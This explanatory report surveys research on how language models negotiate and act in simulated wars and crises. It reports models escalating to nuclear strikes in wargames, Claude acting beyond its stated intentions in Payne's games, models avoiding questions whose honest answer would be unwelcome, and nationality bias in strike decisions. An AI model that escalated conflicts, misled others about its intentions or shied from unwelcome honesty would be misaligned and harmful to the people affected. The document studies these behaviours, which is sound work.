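DiGiovanni says that current models have mostly been poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though his evidence is anecdotal. The experiment with surrogate goals was more encouraging but tested a narrower task. It found that language models could learn to treat harmless threats much like real ones. Neither result shows how models would behave in a high-stakes negotiation. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of such cases, and that results from today's models may not apply to later ones.

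The Center would share its findings with safety teams at AI companies and suggest easy changes, such as adding good explanations of SPIs to training data. It wants to understand the side effects first, because changing how a model bargains could do harm elsewhere. For now, it focuses more on keeping SPIs possible, which is a less controversial request than asking developers to adopt them. But DiGiovanni acknowledges that a conflict could break out before anyone has put an SPI in place, even if SPIs remain possible.

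## How current AI models bargain and handle crises

AI systems may get into disputes long before anyone has built token games or secure boxes for them, so it matters how they behave without them. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models in wargames, simple games where they choose whether to attack, and price negotiations. The models reach most of the commercial deals that would benefit both sides, but they often fight in games that reward attacking.

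### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game against copies of themselves. In each period, both players choose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking while the other does nothing, neither attacking, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

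This is the same ranking as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players have no private information about strength or costs, so such information can't cause a war here, but they have no way to make a binding promise of restraint.

Chupilkin also ran three variants of the game. One added a third player, one told the players that there would be exactly ten periods, and one let them post public messages that both could read from the next period on. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total. The table shows how many ended in war. The figures for individual models follow from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

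| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Some games test the commitment problem by letting the players know when the game will end. This gives them a reason to attack from the start, as with Salib and Goldstein's contracts. All 80 of these games led to war, 60 of them in the first period, and some models gave this argument in their written reasoning. The other games also stopped after ten periods at most, so the only difference was that their players didn't know it.

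Adding a third player makes the commitment problem worse because each player must trust two others. It raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Part of that increase would occur without any change in behaviour, since a war starts if anyone attacks, and three players are more likely than two to include an attacker. If each player had attacked independently at the rate implied by its model's results in the basic game, the average probability of war would still have risen from 65% to about 71%. The rest of the increase appears to come from a change in behaviour, mostly by Sonnet.

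Messages aren't binding, so in theory they can't solve a commitment problem, but they can prevent miscoordination by helping players form the same expectations. The probability of war fell by 22.5 percentage points when players could send messages. The content of the messages can't explain much of this fall, because the number of wars that began in the first period, before anyone had read a message, dropped from 51 to 33. Perhaps the prospect of talking was enough to make the models more willing to risk peace.

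If a game got through the first period peacefully, peace usually lasted. Of the games that did, only 1 of 29 basic games and 1 of 47 games with messages later ended in war. In one game, GPT-5 proposed a rule that either side should announce an attack one period in advance. In other games, it announced that it was attacking immediately.

The differences between models may partly reflect how they interpret the rules. The prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't explain how the rewards from several peaceful periods add up. A player that expects a reward for each peaceful period has much more reason to hold back than one that applies the ranking to the game as a whole.

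### Simulated nuclear crises

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The models chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement.

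At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those that involved tactical use or worse.

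The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Gemini was the least reliable, at 50%. Claude matched its announcements in 84% of its low-level actions, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than announced. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adapt. The game did not penalize lying, so a rational opponent should have discounted Claude's announcements.

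Deadlines changed the results substantially. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. The median of GPT-5.2's highest actions rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one on Payne's scale, where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and a strategic threat at 850. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, when Gemini expected a conventional attack.

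As in Chupilkin's game, the reason may be that a losing side has nothing to gain from restraint on the last turn. But each deadline came with a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Anyone who tests models before using them still has reason to be careful, because a model that looks restrained in an open-ended test may behave quite differently when time is running out.

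All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule meant to imitate accidents changed it to all-out war. The rule randomly replaced 5–15% of nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, focuses on this rule. The rule has also caused confusion in the press. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* describes the accidents, which affected 86% of the games, as if the models had chosen to escalate further than their own reasoning called for.

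### How much of the escalation comes from the rules

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game outright. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the two sides have almost nothing to bargain over except avoiding mutual destruction. Conceding gives away points, which makes it much less surprising that no model conceded anything.

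*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame that supports the same conclusion. Models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and set their own goals. They avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

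League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. With only a few runs of each version, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also differed from Payne's experiment both in leaving the goals open and in letting the models describe their own moves. Both explanations could be right, since a model may have learned from those texts how a leader with an aggressive goal behaves.

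Even if League and Dawson are right, the result is not very reassuring, because a government that used an AI system in a dispute would probably tell it to settle on that government's terms.

Models choose nuclear weapons far less often when they face a single decision. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording of each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of these recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

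These figures and Payne's 95% measure different things. Payne's games average about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of the games would include at least one use. Repetition therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the scoring and how each side responded to the other's escalation.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

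Concern about escalation by language models goes back to a wargame in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model played all eight nations and chose their actions over 14 days. All five models tested escalated, usually through arms races and in rare cases as far as deploying nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are long out of date.

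In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused this game to test whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because it is a small model with little safety training. They varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and added short instructions to its prompt. They ran each version ten times and scored the nations' actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack.

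| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 1, no added instruction | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Added request to balance goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Added request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

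Background information had very little effect on the score, but asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting more than halved it. That request also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation in each game. A lower temperature presumably helped because this model's most likely answers were milder than its less likely ones. A model whose most likely answer was to attack might become more dangerous at a low temperature.

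Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their evidence for this is rather thin because it comes from one small model. They also didn't measure whether the simulated nations achieved their goals, and every nation in a game received the same instruction, so none had to deal with an aggressor.

In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint was so predictable that its opponents took advantage of it. A government might therefore be willing to instruct its own system to show restraint only if its rival did the same. Two governments could agree to use the same instruction, but each would need proof of what was in the other system's prompt.

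### Negotiating over prices

Negotiation experiments usually involve a sale. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the buyer has a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, and neither knows whether any price would suit both.

Models seldom miss a deal when there is a price both sides would accept. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models, and all but GPT-4o-mini, an older model, closed between 93.4% and 99.9% of the possible deals. However, some models reached deals by giving too much away. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest rate of agreement but scored only 0.52 on the benchmark's measure of an agent's gains, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6.

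In the benchmark, some models open with a tough demand and stick to it, others open tough and then concede, and others accept or refuse too readily. All of them gained less when the other side's messages contained useful clues about its position. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, and pressure made their behaviour erratic. They would presumably have done better if they had ignored the tone.

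No single style seems to work best against every opponent. Payne reports that in an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, which he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and did disastrously against hostile opponents. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against the rest. In the nuclear crisis games, Claude habitually went further than it had announced, which won it every game without a deadline but failed in most games with one.

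Even when models reach a deal, they often miss one that would be better for both sides. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks, counting a deal as efficient if no other deal would be better for both sides. The best model, a version of Claude, came close to an efficient deal only 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5% of the time. Each model reached a deal that was both fair and efficient in a little over 8% of cases.

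Delay can waste value too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents with private information agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. Later agreements count as partial failures because the gains shrink with each round.

Better information may not solve these problems. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gave some models access to their partner's preferences. These models quickly identified the partner's priorities, but this didn't reliably get them a better deal, and often the partner benefited instead. Requiring each model to state what it would give and what it requested in return didn't help either. Disclosure can remove a reason for conflict between AI systems, but the systems still have to use what they learn to reach a good settlement.

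The high rate of agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how models would behave in a crisis. A failed sale leaves both sides where they started, and neither can seize the goods. In Chupilkin's game, by contrast, each player can gain by striking first, and three of the four models usually fought.

### Spite and other conflict-prone preferences

Models might also fight because they have conflict-prone preferences, which make conflict seem less bad to them. The clearest case is spite, a willingness to give something up to harm someone else. Clifton also describes unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. If two unforgiving agents prefer different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

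Clifton suggests that training could produce spite by accident if it favours agents that do better than their opponents. Suppose one agent earns 5 while its opponent earns 6, and another earns 4 while its opponent earns 2. A developer who keeps the agents that beat their opponents will keep the second, which earned less but limited its opponent to 2. Biologists have proposed that evolution can favour spite in much the same way.

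In the worked case from the beginning, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the bargaining range ran from 0.5 to 0.7. If training has made each side value its own payoff minus half of the other's, war is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to A and 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 to B. A peaceful split that gives A a share x is worth x − (1 − x)/2 to A, so A prefers it to war only if x is above about 0.57. By the same calculation, B prefers it only if x is below about 0.63. The bargaining range has shrunk by two thirds. If each side cared only about the difference between the two payoffs, no split would be better than war for both.

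Systems could also acquire such preferences from people, because a model that learns from human choices may copy the biases that lead people into fights they later regret. Clifton proposes finding and removing the training environments that reward conflict-prone preferences, provided this doesn't make the agents less competitive. He also suggests adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour to correct it, and better tools for examining what happens inside a model.

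None of the wargames or negotiations above measures spite. An attack in Chupilkin's game may reflect self-interest or caution, and Payne's scoring rewards every player for its opponent's losses. A proper test would let a model give up some of its own payoff to harm another player, with nothing to gain from the harm.

Such a test should probably observe what models do instead of asking them. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares people's ratings of motives with those of Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models that were playing human respondents. Because the models underrepresented malice, a questionnaire could easily miss spite. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) used a more promising method in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models avoided, for example, tedious work and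 questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Researchers could adapt this method to offer choices that harm another agent.

### Role-play, wording and stakes

The roles that models are given in a wargame can influence the result. Payne based his two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The briefing described one leader as "unpredictable" and "dramatic", so Gemini may only have been following the briefing when it praised its own unpredictable reputation in that role. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how much they would escalate with a different briefing.

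Models' answers can also vary when a question is changed slightly or just repeated. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose them most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that treating countries differently may sometimes be good strategy, but their test can't be used to determine when it is.

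An informal test in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) found a larger effect of nationality. The model had to decide whether to order a strike that would save 1,000 of its own side's civilians but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the victims were Iranian and in none when they were American. If this result holds up, it is a serious problem for using a model as a mediator, because one side would have good reason to suspect bias.

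But the result did not hold for Claude Opus 5.5, and it was weaker for Haiku 5.5. If findings don't carry over between models of the same generation, they are even less likely to hold several generations later. Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the ones he tested, and Anthropic has since gone from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5.

The models also face no real consequences for their actions. Rivera and colleagues told the models they tested that their actions would have real-world consequences, according to a policy brief from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI. A model may not believe this, and it might act differently if it did. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do.

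When a model escalates often in a wargame, the cause may be the game more than the model. Comparing models with human players helps show which, because people don't face real stakes in a wargame either. Max Lamparth and colleagues made this comparison in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, Lamparth's team found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

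### Whether the results apply to more capable systems

The best reason to think these results carry over to more capable systems is that Chupilkin's changes to the game had similar effects on models that behaved very differently. In the basic game, Sonnet never attacked and GPT-5 nearly always fought, yet both went to war every time they knew when the game would end. More capable systems will face the same incentives unless the rules change.

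There is little sign that greater capability alone makes models more peaceful. GPT-5 fought more often than the smaller GPT-5 Mini in every version of the game except the one where every model fought, though this is only one pair of models. Wang and colleagues found that models' preferences become stronger and more coherent as capability increases, so if training did produce spite, a more capable model might act on it more consistently.

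On the other hand, the models were trained on text that covers the theory these games are supposed to test. When Gemini wrote that it would "use backward induction", it was applying a textbook method. A system that reasoned for itself might detect when that method gives poor results, as it can in games with a known end, where people often cooperate for a while and earn more by doing so. Developers may also train later models differently once they know about these failures.

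A bigger difference is that the players in these experiments could not bind themselves or inspect each other, whereas more capable systems might be able to. The results are therefore better evidence about what happens without mechanisms for doing so than about how well those mechanisms would work. The direction of the effects also seems more reliable than the rates, which depend heavily on the model and the wording.

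Researchers have tested some mechanisms separately, such as surrogate goals and programs that read each other's code, and the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test how models reason about safe Pareto improvements. Chupilkin's game would be an easy place to test a conditional commitment. Each player could bind itself to do nothing for all ten periods if the other did the same. In theory, this would make peace an equilibrium even when both players know when the game will end, and researchers could easily see whether GPT-5 accepted the offer.
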